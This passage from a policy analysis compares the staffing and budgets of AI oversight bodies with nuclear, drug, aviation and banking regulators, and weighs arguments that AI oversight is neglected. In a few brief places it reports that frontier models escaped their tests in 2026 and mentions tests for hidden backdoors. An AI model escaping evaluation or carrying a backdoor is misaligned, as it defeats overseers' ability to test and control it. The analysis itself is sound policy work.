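| People misuse models on purpose | Different staff | Much of the work is cyber defence, biosecurity and policing |

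Comparing headcounts can hide the need for staff with different skills, because a headcount treats all employees as equal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) argues that agencies need technical and regulatory expertise together. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted nuclear power until 1975, shows what can happen otherwise. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the examiners who ran its licensing hearings after 1957 were lawyers with no training in reactors, and the rules barred them from consulting the AEC's engineers in private. When the Yankee Atomic Electric Company submitted two licence amendments with several minor design changes, the engineers saw no effect on safety, but the examiner still stopped the hearing for 45 days until an expert committee had looked at the amendments. Hiring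 another lawyer would not have supplied the missing technical knowledge, and in 1962 the AEC switched to boards with two technical experts and one hearing examiner.

AI lacks standards partly because its regulation is new. Nuclear regulators also started work before they had the standards they needed. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had no rules for some of the activities it now had to license. *Containing the Atom*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, reports that in 1965 a review panel drawn mostly from the industry was still asking for clearer technical guidelines. AI standards may be harder to write, though, because engineers at least agreed on what a reactor accident was.

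Nuclear regulators, like AI oversight bodies, have to guard against deliberate misuse. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cites an internal Atomic Energy Commission study that found the protection of privately held bomb-grade material "entirely inadequate" against theft. This was partly because protecting the material got less attention than reactor safety. The committee proposed a separate bureau for this work, equal in rank to the one for reactors. An AI body could have the same problem if its misuse specialists had to compete for staff with colleagues who study accidents.

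### Licensing or resilience

Supporters of licensing, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, look to the drug regulator as a model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan instead recommend that governments make resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risks.

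Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting releases would therefore delay access by a few months at most, and a longer delay would require restricting open models too, and perhaps research. They prefer defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

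If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the NRC is a poor comparator for CAISI, and the important capacity shortages are in cyber defence, public health and industry regulators. Those shortages could be larger than CAISI's, because resilience needs many agencies to do more work and to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little of it so far.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument works better for misuse by outsiders than for accidents. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, but the NRC mostly tries to prevent accidents at power plants, which does not depend on keeping uranium scarce. They also object to placing burdens on companies for what other people do with their tools. But when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests in the summer of 2026, nobody had misused a released product, so a reactor regulator is a closer match for that kind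 of harm than a treaty against the spread of weapons. Even for misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

### Other reference classes

AI oversight bodies are usually compared with regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and banking, but other public bodies also deal with hazards that resemble AI in some way. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, deals with deliberate attacks through software. Data protection authorities regulate a technology that nearly every company uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories whose products have both peaceful and military uses. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot write rules or impose fines.

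The table compares the regulators' total staff with the 33 people CAISSI's budget might pay for and with UK AISI's 100 technical staff. The figures, except the NRC's, are approximate and commonly quoted.

| Body | Staff | Relative to CAISSI | Relative to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, late 2025 | 2,400 | 73 times | 24 times |
| NRC, operating reactors, 2026 | 1,747 | 53 times | 17 times |
| British data protection regulator, 2024 | 1,000 | 30 times | 10 times |
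| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 2024 | 500 | 15 times | 5 times |
| Irish data protection authority, 2022 | 200 | 6 times | 2 times |
| US Chemical Safety Board, 2024 | 45 | 1.4 times | Half |

CAISSI is tiny compared with CISA but about the same size as the Chemical Safety Board, which has a similar budget of roughly $14 million. The board may be the better match in one respect, since neither it nor CAISSI can punish anyone. But the board investigates a few accidents at a time after they happen, while CAISSI is supposed to examine models before anything goes wrong.

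Dividing staff numbers by the number of organisations overseen can reverse the gap between AI oversight bodies and mature regulators. More than a million organisations pay fees to the British data protection regulator, which has less than one employee per thousand of them. UK AISI has 20 technical staff per frontier developer. A data protection authority mostly waits for complaints and reports of breaches. That could be a realistic model for overseeing the many businesses that use AI, but it would be a poor one for the few companies that build frontier models.

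Controls on dangerous pathogens are another useful comparison, because they too are meant to stop deliberate misuse. In the United States a laboratory must register before holding anthrax, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. About 230 laboratories are registered. Two government departments share the programme, which makes its staff hard to count. Its methods depend on the pathogen staying in a known building, so they could protect the weights of a closed model but not those of a model that anyone can download.

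### Analogies and the policies they suggest

Comparing AI with another technology can influence policy as well as the capacity figures. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a nuclear weapon and electricity. He finds that analogies can affect which inventions get funding, how researchers study a technology, which problems reach politicians, which remedies politicians consider and how courts apply the law.

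In one of his examples, the US military came to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. This supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Calling AI a "product" similarly suggests regulating it under product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

Maas cites a 2011 study in which the choice of metaphor had a limited effect on people's policy preferences. Those who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour social remedies than those who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups still preferred tougher law enforcement.

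Maas warns that several analogies are always available and that each favours some policies over others, though he does not reject analogies altogether. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) is more sceptical, and argues that modern AI is too new and too poorly understood for confident analogies. Staffing comparisons are open to the same criticism. "AI needs an NRC" and "AI needs a Chemical Safety Board" both sound reasonable, but the first implies almost 40 times as many staff as the second, so using only one of them mostly determines the answer.

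### Regulators at the same age

Comparing regulators at the same age removes one source of unfairness. For nuclear regulation, that means counting from 1954. At the end of 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) division that handled licensing had 143 people, according to Mazuzan and Walker. The division also promoted civilian uses of nuclear energy, and 58 of its staff were at Oak Ridge, mainly to license radioactive isotopes. The group that judged reactor safety began with an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries. Within about a year it had 14 professionals, and in 1960 there were 15 technical reviewers. By 1964 the AEC had 32 engineers reviewing reactor applications, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history.

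The records for the other industries are less clear. American aviation regulation began in 1926, but most of the early money went on beacons and airways. The start of drug regulation could be either 1906, when Congress banned adulterated food and medicines, or 1938, when companies first had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The table uses both dates. Its aviation and drug figures are rough and need checking against annual reports before use.

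| Body | Years after it began | Staff | Yearly budget in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC reactor safety reviewers, 1956 | 2 | 14 | $5 million (estimate) |
| AEC reactor safety reviewers, 1964 | 10 | 32 | $11 million (estimate) |
| Aviation regulation, 1930 | 4 | Unknown | Perhaps $20 million |
| Aviation regulation, 1936 | 10 | Unknown | Perhaps $20 million |
| Food and drug regulation, 1908 | 2 | 400, mostly for food | $25 million |
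| FDA, 1948 | 10 | 1,000, mostly for food | $70 million |
| CAISSI, 2026 | 3 | 33 (estimate) | $15 million |
| UK AISI, 2026 | 3 | More than 100 | $89 million |
| EU AI Office, enforcement units, 2026 | 2 | 71 | Unknown |

The AEC budgets are what its reviewers would cost today at $350,000 each, the rate that IFP uses for CAISSI's technical staff.

The AI bodies are not small for their age. UK AISI has about three times as many technical staff as the AEC had reactor reviewers in 1964, after ten years, and CAISI may already match the AEC's figure. Drug review at the FDA was also still small in 1960, 22 years after the 1938 law, with seven full-time and four part-time physicians to review new drugs.

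An advisory committee of 15 outside experts helped the AEC's reviewers. It met for about three days a month, which adds up to 540 working days a year, or between two and three full-time people. Other parts of the AEC and agencies such as the Weather Bureau also advised on applications. Even if this help had doubled the reviewers' capacity, it would have equalled fewer people in 1964 than UK AISI has now.

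The AEC had almost the same number of reviewers as CAISSI has people now, but about 130 times as many relative to its industry's sales. American nuclear plants generated about 3.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 1964. At one cent each, that was worth $33 million, or about $350 million today, so the AEC had roughly 90 reviewers per billion dollars of sales. CAISSI has 0.7 people per billion dollars, assuming, as earlier, that Americans buy $50 billion of frontier AI a year.

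Sales are a poor measure of a regulator's workload. In 1960 the AEC assigned one or two reviewers to each application. With 25 frontier models a year, CAISI has 1.3 people per model and UK AISI has four. By that measure, CAISI is about as well staffed as the early AEC, and UK AISI is better staffed.

That is not very reassuring, because the early AEC soon had too few staff. In November 1966 its head of reactor licensing complained that they were "swamped", and by 1970 the average review of a construction permit took more than 18 months. The AEC could at least make companies wait, whereas most AI models reach the public whether or not a government has finished testing them. An AI body that takes ten years to grow will also have missed many generations of models.

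### Growth before and after disasters

Aviation and drug regulators gained many of their powers after people died. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress passed a new drug law the next year. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, led to a stricter law in 1962. A plane crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, and a new aviation law and agency followed in 1938. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the FAA.

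The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, was already large before the Three Mile Island accident. The AEC had about 1,400 regulatory staff in fiscal 1974, five years earlier, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations. It had hired them mainly because utilities were ordering so many reactors. The NRC grew further after the accident.

This history makes it hard to tell why AI bodies are small. AI may not yet have caused a disaster large enough to make politicians act, in which case the bodies may be too small for the danger, or the danger itself may be small. In other industries, governments have often waited for deaths before acting, so the size of an AI body before a disaster is weak evidence about the risk.

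### Choosing the regulators that became large

People looking for a comparator usually think of the NRC, the FAA or the FDA, which are well known partly because they became large. They rarely consider regulators that stayed small or disappeared. This survivorship bias exaggerates the gap in capacity between AI oversight bodies and other regulators.

Suppose ten industries each get a new regulator. Fifty years later, two have 2,000 staff each, three have 300 each and five have 50 each, for an average of 515. Someone who compares an AI body only with the two largest will use a benchmark that is too high, at almost four times the average.

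Some regulators and regulatory programmes have shut down. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* uses railways as an analogy in proposing utility-style rules for the cloud companies that supply AI's computing power. The agency that regulated American railways, the Interstate Commerce Commission, closed at the end of 1995 after Congress had removed most of its control over prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which set air fares, had closed a decade earlier. A programme to protect about 3,200 chemical plants from terrorists stopped in July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire.

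The hazards that large regulators oversee are not a random sample. Congress may have kept the NRC and the FAA because reactors and aircraft stayed dangerous, whereas it decided that competition could control rail and air fares. Someone who thinks frontier AI could kill many people has a good reason to compare it with other technologies that can. But it is a mistake to treat the size of these regulators as typical of what happens when a government starts to regulate something.

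### Why an existing staffing level may be wrong

Even a regulator that was perfectly comparable to an AI oversight body might have too many or too few staff. An agency's size depends on its workload, but also on budget politics, old forecasts and who pays for it. The nuclear industry's complaint that the NRC inspects too much is one sign that people disagree about the right level of staffing.

The regulatory staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew by about 50 percent from 1965 to 1970, while their licensing and inspection cases grew by about 600 percent, so each person had nearly five times as many cases. Hiring almost stopped in 1968 because President Johnson, and then President Nixon, limited government spending. The AEC's chairman personally asked Nixon for money to hire more regulators, with little success. The AEC's staffing in 1970 was therefore a poor benchmark, because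 it reflected a hiring freeze rather than the workload.

In the 2000s, by contrast, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of new reactors, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Most of the reactors were never built, and the NRC had to shrink. A benchmark taken from those years would have included staff hired for applications that never arrived.

Budgets can also jump because of reorganisation. The regulatory arm of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had $54.4 million in fiscal 1974, or about $360 million in today's money. Its replacement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was due to get $125.4 million the next year. About three-quarters of the increase was for safety research, which another part of the AEC had managed until then.

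Finding the right staffing level requires knowing how much harm an additional employee prevents and comparing that with the cost. Hardly anyone has measured this for nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) comes close, finding that when an operating licence review took 1 percent longer, the plant later had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. This suggests that the AEC's hurried reviewers could have prevented some problems with more time. But the plants with the longest reviews may have differed in other ways, and the study does not put a price on the events avoided. It is some evidence that early nuclear regulation was understaffed, but it does not show how many reviewers would have been enough.

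## Estimating AI staffing from the work to be done

Analysts can also estimate how many people an AI body needs without using another industry as a benchmark. They list the body's tasks, estimate the staff for each one, and then add the other costs:

staff = (technical staff for each task, added up) + support staff

budget = (staff × cost per person) + overhead + contracts + computing

For a repeated task such as testing new models, the number of staff needed is the number of cases a year times the hours per case, divided by the hours one person works a year. Other tasks, such as following AI development in China, cannot be divided into cases, so someone has to judge how big the team should be.

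### The estimate for the American centre

IFP has published the most detailed estimate, for CAISI. It took the centre's tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an announcement by the commerce secretary, and grouped them into four workstreams. It then consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" version that performs all its tasks would cost $84 million.

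The table shows the equipped version. Its last column is each cost divided by $350,000, IFP's figure for the full cost of a technical post. This assumes that the costs cover only personnel.

| Workstream | Examples of the work | Cost per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | Hire researchers, run hackathons, work with the Pentagon's research agency | $3.5 million | 10 |
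| Develop evaluations and standards | Build tests for weapons risks and hidden backdoors | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | Test American and foreign models, study AI use abroad | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and coordinate | Work with companies and international standards bodies | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | | $52.0 million | About 149 |

IFP's ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff adds 15 to 25 people, or $5–9 million. Including IFP's shares for overhead (10 percent), contracts (10 percent) and computing (8 percent) brings the total to $74–79 million, slightly less than IFP's "up to $84M". Leadership posts or programme costs may account for the difference. With the same percentages, $84 million would fund about 185 people and $26 million about 57.

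The limited centre would still test new models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It would meet industry only twice a year and have little time to advise intelligence agencies. Much of the extra $58 million therefore pays for more frequent tests and wider cooperation. Dropping the first and last workstreams, which some may consider unnecessary, would bring the equipped centre's cost to about $55–58 million.

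The administration's $27 million request for 2027 is close to the limited version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that IFP considers much better at autonomous cyberattacks than earlier ones.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill on the centre, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At IFP's costs, that would pay for about 220 people. He had withdrawn his amendment for that sum because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. His figure is therefore an informed guess, and its closeness to IFP's only weakly supports either estimate.

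### Higher pay and more computing

IFP applies one salary, $195,200, to all staff, and acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. At the same hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they could easily earn more at private companies.

The next table recalculates both versions of the centre. The second row doubles every salary to about $390,000 but leaves contracts, computing and NIST's other costs per post unchanged.

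| Assumption | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's figures | $26 million | $84 million |
| Salaries doubled | $38 million | $124 million |
| Ten times the computing | $42 million | $135 million |
| Both | $54 million | $175 million |

Federal pay rules probably would not allow such high salaries for most staff. But if they did and the budget stayed at $84 million, the equipped centre could employ about 119 people instead of 185.

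Computing is the less certain input. IFP's 8 percent comes to about $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre. If the staff tested 25 models on 200 long tasks each, with ten attempts per task, the centre could spend about $114 on each of the 50,000 attempts. If an AI agent worked for days on a task and each attempt cost $1,100, the centre would need almost ten times as much. A fixed percentage of payroll predicts these costs poorly because they depend on the number of models and the length of the tasks.

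The Federation of American Scientists' rival proposal calls for 80 to 150 technical staff and more expensive facilities. Its running cost of $67–155 million a year works out at $0.8–1.0 million per technical post, compared with less than $0.6 million in IFP's plan. Some tests require the centre to hold a copy of the model's weights, which foreign governments might try to steal. The proposal therefore includes a computing facility with no connection to outside networks.

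The federation cites an estimate that testing would take 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Renting 512 of them for a full year, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, would cost about $11 million. Protecting them against a hostile government could cost much more.

### Estimates for Europe

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This number is harder to check because Lawfare reports it without the calculation behind it. Eight think tanks later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The letter shows support for the number, but it is a second estimate only if the signatories did their own calculation.

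The size of the proposed increase also depends on the starting point. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the unit that evaluates models. Going from that unit's 36 people to 160 would more than quadruple the staff, while starting from the 71 people in the two enforcement units would slightly more than double it. If the recommendation covers lawyers and case handlers as well as evaluators, 71 is the fairer starting point.

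Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, asked for even more staff in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). He wanted over 200 people in two of the AI Office's units by the end of 2025. He pointed to the British institute, which he put at over 150 staff, and to the Commission's promise of 200 people to enforce its law on online platforms. Because his number comes from comparing regulators rather than from a list of tasks, it cannot serve as a check on the other comparisons.

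The Commission's estimate of 53 staff for its 2025 amendments to the AI Act starts from a list of tasks, but it covers the supervision of certain AI systems rather than the models underlying them. The financial statement, published by the Council of the EU, lists reading technical documents and source code, supervising real-world tests, handling incidents and complaints, certifying some systems before sale and imposing penalties. It does not give the number of systems or the hours needed per case.

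National authorities would need 117 people for the same work, according to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Central supervision could plausibly need less than half as many, because otherwise each of the 27 countries would need its own specialists. However, the Commission was arguing for central supervision, so it had a reason to keep its estimate of central staff low and its estimate of national staff high.

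Staff are much cheaper in Brussels. According to the same statement, the 53 people would cost about €5.8 million in 2027, or €109,000 each. At that rate, Pour Demain's 160 people would cost about €17.5 million a year (roughly $21 million), compared with $56 million at IFP's $350,000 each. The lower cost may come with more vacancies. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer.

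The office's current expansion may contribute less to the 160 than it seems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which is also the number of new posts in the Commission's estimate for AI systems. If they are the same posts, some of the new staff will work on chatbots and online platforms instead of the underlying models.

### What AI tools do to the workload

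None of these estimates explicitly accounts for AI tools, which could greatly change the number of evaluators needed. AI agents could do some of the most time-consuming work, such as finding the best set-up for each model and reading its written reasoning.

A simple formula shows the possible effect:

new staff = old staff × [(1 − a) + a ÷ s] × w

Here a is the share of the work that tools can speed up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and w is the growth in the total amount of work. IFP's equipped centre has about 109 people who build and run tests. If tools made 60 percent of their work five times as fast, the centre would need 57 people for the same amount of testing. Even with infinitely fast tools, it would need 44, because people would still have to do the other 40 percent.

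But the amount of work may grow. Developers use AI tools too, so they may release models more often. More capable models also need longer and harder tests, which produce more material to read. In this example, the saving disappears once the work grows by a factor of 1.9.

Someone also has to check the tools. The AI agents that METR and Redwood Research used to investigate the escape of OpenAI's models were often unreliable. Checking is especially important if the agent runs on the model under test or a closely related one, because it may share the faults that the evaluators are looking for.

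Tools also move spending from salaries to computing. Cutting 52 posts would save IFP's centre about $20 million a year, including overhead. That is three and a half times its computing allowance, but the agents that replaced those staff could use up much of the saving. An AI oversight body with few staff might therefore still need a large budget.

### Mandates, motives and borrowed numbers

A task-based estimate can only be as accurate as its list of tasks. IFP's list comes from a plan that recommends actions but doesn't legally require them. In June 2026, Trump's executive order gave other agencies the lead on testing frontier models' cyber abilities, so some of the posts in IFP's plan may now belong at the NSA or the Treasury. The centre's role could change again, as Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l’IA CAISSI sans direction* (2026) described it in November as leaderless and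 moving closer to the White House.

The list can also be too short. None of IFP's four workstreams covers investigating accidents inside AI companies, although the need for this became obvious in the summer of 2026. Such gaps are easy to fix. A team of 20 investigators would add about $9 million a year at IFP's costs.

The people who make these estimates mostly want larger AI bodies. IFP is asking Congress for the money, Voss worked on the law he wants the Commission to enforce, and Obernolte is promoting his own bill. This is a reason to check their assumptions, and readers can check IFP's because it publishes its cost model. If every team in its equipped centre were 30 percent too large, the right budget would be about $65 million, still more than four times the current one. IFP calls its staffing conservative because research on finding backdoors could absorb many more people.

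IFP compared its staffing estimate with existing bodies such as UK AISI, and took its ratio of support staff from UK AISI and METR. At IFP's costs, UK AISI's £66 million would pay for about 195 people, while the equipped American centre would have 185. This similarity does not confirm either number, because UK AISI influenced IFP's estimate.

### Agreement with the ratios from other industries

The table shows these estimates next to the ratios from nuclear power, medicines and banking, which are based on assumptions of five frontier developers and 25 new models a year.

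| Basis | Staff | Method |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited centre | 57 | Tasks |
| OCC examiners at a fairly large bank | 105 | Ratio |
| FDA review of a novel drug | 131 | Ratio |
| Pour Demain | At least 160 | Unknown |
| NRC review of a construction permit | 175 | Ratio |
| IFP, equipped centre | 185 | Tasks, checked against peers |
| Voss | Over 200 | Comparison |
| Obernolte, at IFP's costs | 220 | Judgement |
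| NRC staff per reactor company | 440 | Ratio |
| Examiners at JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | 550 | Ratio |

Staffing for IFP's equipped centre is close to the ratios for reviewing one product at a time but much lower than those for supervising a company all year, as expected for a centre that would test models and write standards without inspecting companies or enforcing rules. The EU AI Office does supervise companies, so Pour Demain's staffing figure of 160 looks low next to the reactor and JPMorgan ratios, although those ratios come from much larger companies with many more sites and employees to oversee.

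The close match with drug and reactor reviews is partly luck. For 50 new models a year, the FDA ratio would give 262 people and the NRC ratio 350, compared with 52 and 70 for ten models. IFP's total would change less, because nearly half of its technical posts are for building tests and standards, and the amount of that work mostly does not depend on the number of models.

AI bodies could make both methods more reliable by recording how many hours they spend on each model, as FDA reviewers do for each drug. IFP's 39 posts for monitoring and running tests would provide at most 2,300 hours per model, less than a third of the time the FDA spends on a novel drug. Without such records, nobody can say whether that is enough.

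## From a capacity gap to a claim of neglect

By IFP's estimate, the American centre is $69 million a year short of what its tasks would cost. People who quote gaps like this often go on to say that AI oversight is neglected and deserves more money. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI bodies have less capacity per unit of risk than other regulators.
2. More capacity would reduce the harm.
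3. The next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere.
4. So AI oversight is neglected.

Step 1 requires a measure of risk, and informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands. Step 2 requires evidence that extra staff change what companies do. Studies of bank supervisors and drug reviewers provide some, but those officials had legal powers that most AI bodies lack. Step 3 requires an estimate of what extra money would achieve in AI oversight and in the main alternatives. Hardly anyone who quotes the capacity gap attempts such an estimate.

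Anyone deciding where to put money could skip step 1, because an AI body might be the best place for the next dollar even if it has as much capacity per unit of risk as the NRC. A body with far less capacity might still be a bad place for that dollar, for instance because companies won't share their models with it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for step 3 is a framework created by the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours sets out a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and calls the first two factors scale and solvability.

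| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness in this sense can be calculated from the budget. An extra $1 million raises a $15 million budget by 6.7 percent and an $84 million budget by 1.2 percent.

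The NRC's budget is not in the formula, so a comparison with nuclear regulators does not measure neglect. It can suggest that a larger AI body would still find useful work, which is relevant to tractability. The argument above also treats neglectedness as its conclusion, although it is an input to step 3. Someone who infers neglect from a high return and then cites it as a further reason to give counts the neglect twice.

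80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. Yearly spending of $10 million scores 8 for neglectedness and $100 million scores 6, so CAISI's present budget scores about 7.6 and IFP's equipped centre about 6.2. The difference is 1.5 points before rounding. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their total scores differ by at least four points.

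### Why returns might be logarithmic

To get from neglectedness to a ranking, one has to assume something about tractability. The common assumption is that each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem. Total value then rises with the logarithm of spending, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to one over current spending:

value = k × ln(spending)

value of the next dollar = k ÷ spending

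The mathematician Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a field contains many separate tasks, ranging smoothly from very cheap to very expensive, and the expensive ones are no more valuable on average than the cheap ones. If people do the cheapest tasks first, they might finish a batch costing $1 million each, then a similar number costing $10 million each. The later batch costs ten times as much and does about as much good. The result is nearly the same if people know enough to start with the tasks that offer the best value for money.

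Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of the same series, reports support for the pattern in data on drug approvals and research progress, among other things. But the approximation can fail near the beginning and end of a field, and AI oversight is near its beginning. It also fails if one task is worth far more than all the others, which could easily be true here if most of the value of testing lies in catching one very dangerous model.

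Other curves are possible. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) assumes by default that its grants have logarithmic returns. For GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly covers global health, it used a flatter curve, on which the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.375. An extra dollar is 5.6 times as valuable to a $15 million centre as to an $84 million one under logarithmic returns, but only 1.9 times as valuable under the flatter curve.

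### The $15 million and $84 million centres

The table gives the value per million dollars of adding money to each centre, with k set to 1 and spending measured in millions.

| Extra money | Logarithmic returns | With a threshold at $26 million | With hiring limited to ten people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million on top of $15 million | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| $11 million on top of $15 million | 0.050 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
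| $69 million on top of $15 million | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| $1 million on top of $84 million | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

With plain logarithmic returns, any of these sums does more good at the small centre. Each million of the full $69 million is worth on average less than half as much as the first, so applying the first million's value to the whole increase would overstate its benefit.

The threshold column sets the threshold at $26 million, the size of IFP's limited centre, which is the smallest version the think tank expects to contribute meaningfully. It assumes that a centre below this size achieves a tenth of what the logarithmic curve predicts. The next million is then worth only half as much to the small centre as to the large one, while the $11 million that takes the small centre over the threshold is by far the best value in the table. The one-tenth figure is invented, but any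 sharp threshold makes small increases look poor and the increase that crosses it look very good.

CAISI published useful evaluations on about $15 million, so any real threshold is probably less strict than this one. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common inside single organisations than across whole problems, which is a reason to take the idea of a threshold seriously. The administration's $27 million request would just meet the threshold used here, but the $11 million base without the expansion would not.

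In the last column, each centre can add only ten people a year, who would cost about $4.5 million including overhead, contracts and computing. Any money beyond that achieves nothing that year. The first million keeps its full value, but the average value of the $69 million falls by 85 percent. With both problems at once, the centre would need more than two years to hire enough people to pass the threshold.

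If hiring is the limit, changing how the government recruits could help more than a larger appropriation. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames burdensome federal procedures. It proposes higher salaries for technical staff, more hiring outside the ordinary civil service rules, and a reserve of specialists who would keep their private careers.

### Whose spending counts

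The logarithmic argument applies to a field of work, so the spending in the formula should be everyone's spending on that work. If CAISSI and UK AISI ran the same tests and shared every result, the relevant budget would be their combined $104 million. An extra dollar would be worth the same at either body, so CAISSI's smaller budget would be no reason to prefer funding it. In practice, they share only some results, and each advises its own government.

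Charitable money makes a much larger difference. The rows of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. About half of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and is on track for over $1 billion this year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously UK AISI's chief scientist. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, which per year is more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

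Dividing by $1.8 billion instead of $15 million lowers the neglectedness score by about four points, enough to change the verdict. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and recommends using the same definition for every factor. Someone who counts only CAISSI's budget should therefore count only the harm that CAISSI could prevent, not the whole risk from AI.

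Much of the charitable money pays for work that no public tester would do. A rough correction is to count only the part that replaces public work:

relevant spending = public spending + (outside spending × share that substitutes for it)

If 1 percent of the $1.8 billion substitutes for CAISSI's work, relevant spending is $33 million and the next dollar is worth 45 percent of what CAISSI's budget alone would suggest. If 10 percent does, the figure falls to 8 percent. Nobody has measured the share, and it must differ a lot between tasks. If a non-profit runs a cyberattack test before release, a public body may not need to run it. But a university team that invents a better test for hidden backdoors makes public evaluators more productive, which raises the value of public money.

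Accident investigation is the clearest case so far of a charity substituting for a public body. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Redwood could help investigate July's attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI brought it in. A charity can do a public investigator's work, but it has no right to enter a company without permission.

### Safety staff inside companies

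AI companies' safety teams are larger than the public oversight bodies, but small relative to the companies themselves. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures from the column: about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The total comes without a definition of safety work, and team sizes vary widely, with reports putting OpenAI's at about 200 people and xAI's at two or three.

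Banks employ far more people than AI companies do to check their own conduct. By commonly quoted figures, JPMorgan Chase added about 13,000 compliance and control staff between 2012 and 2014, equal to 5 percent of its workforce. That is almost 120 new employees for each of the 110 or so examiners stationed at the bank in 2012. The four AI companies have fewer than two safety employees for each of the roughly 200 people at CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's enforcement units.

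Spending also differs. At an assumed $150,000 each, JPMorgan's extra staff would cost about $2 billion a year, more than the OCC spends on supervising all national banks. At a generous assumption of $1 million each, the AI safety staff would cost about $370 million. The jobs differ, because many AI safety staff do research while bank compliance staff mostly check that colleagues follow existing rules. Still, the comparison suggests that AI companies' own efforts do not make up for small public bodies. Banks' private effort grew because supervisors and prosecutors demanded it, so private and public effort are partly complements.
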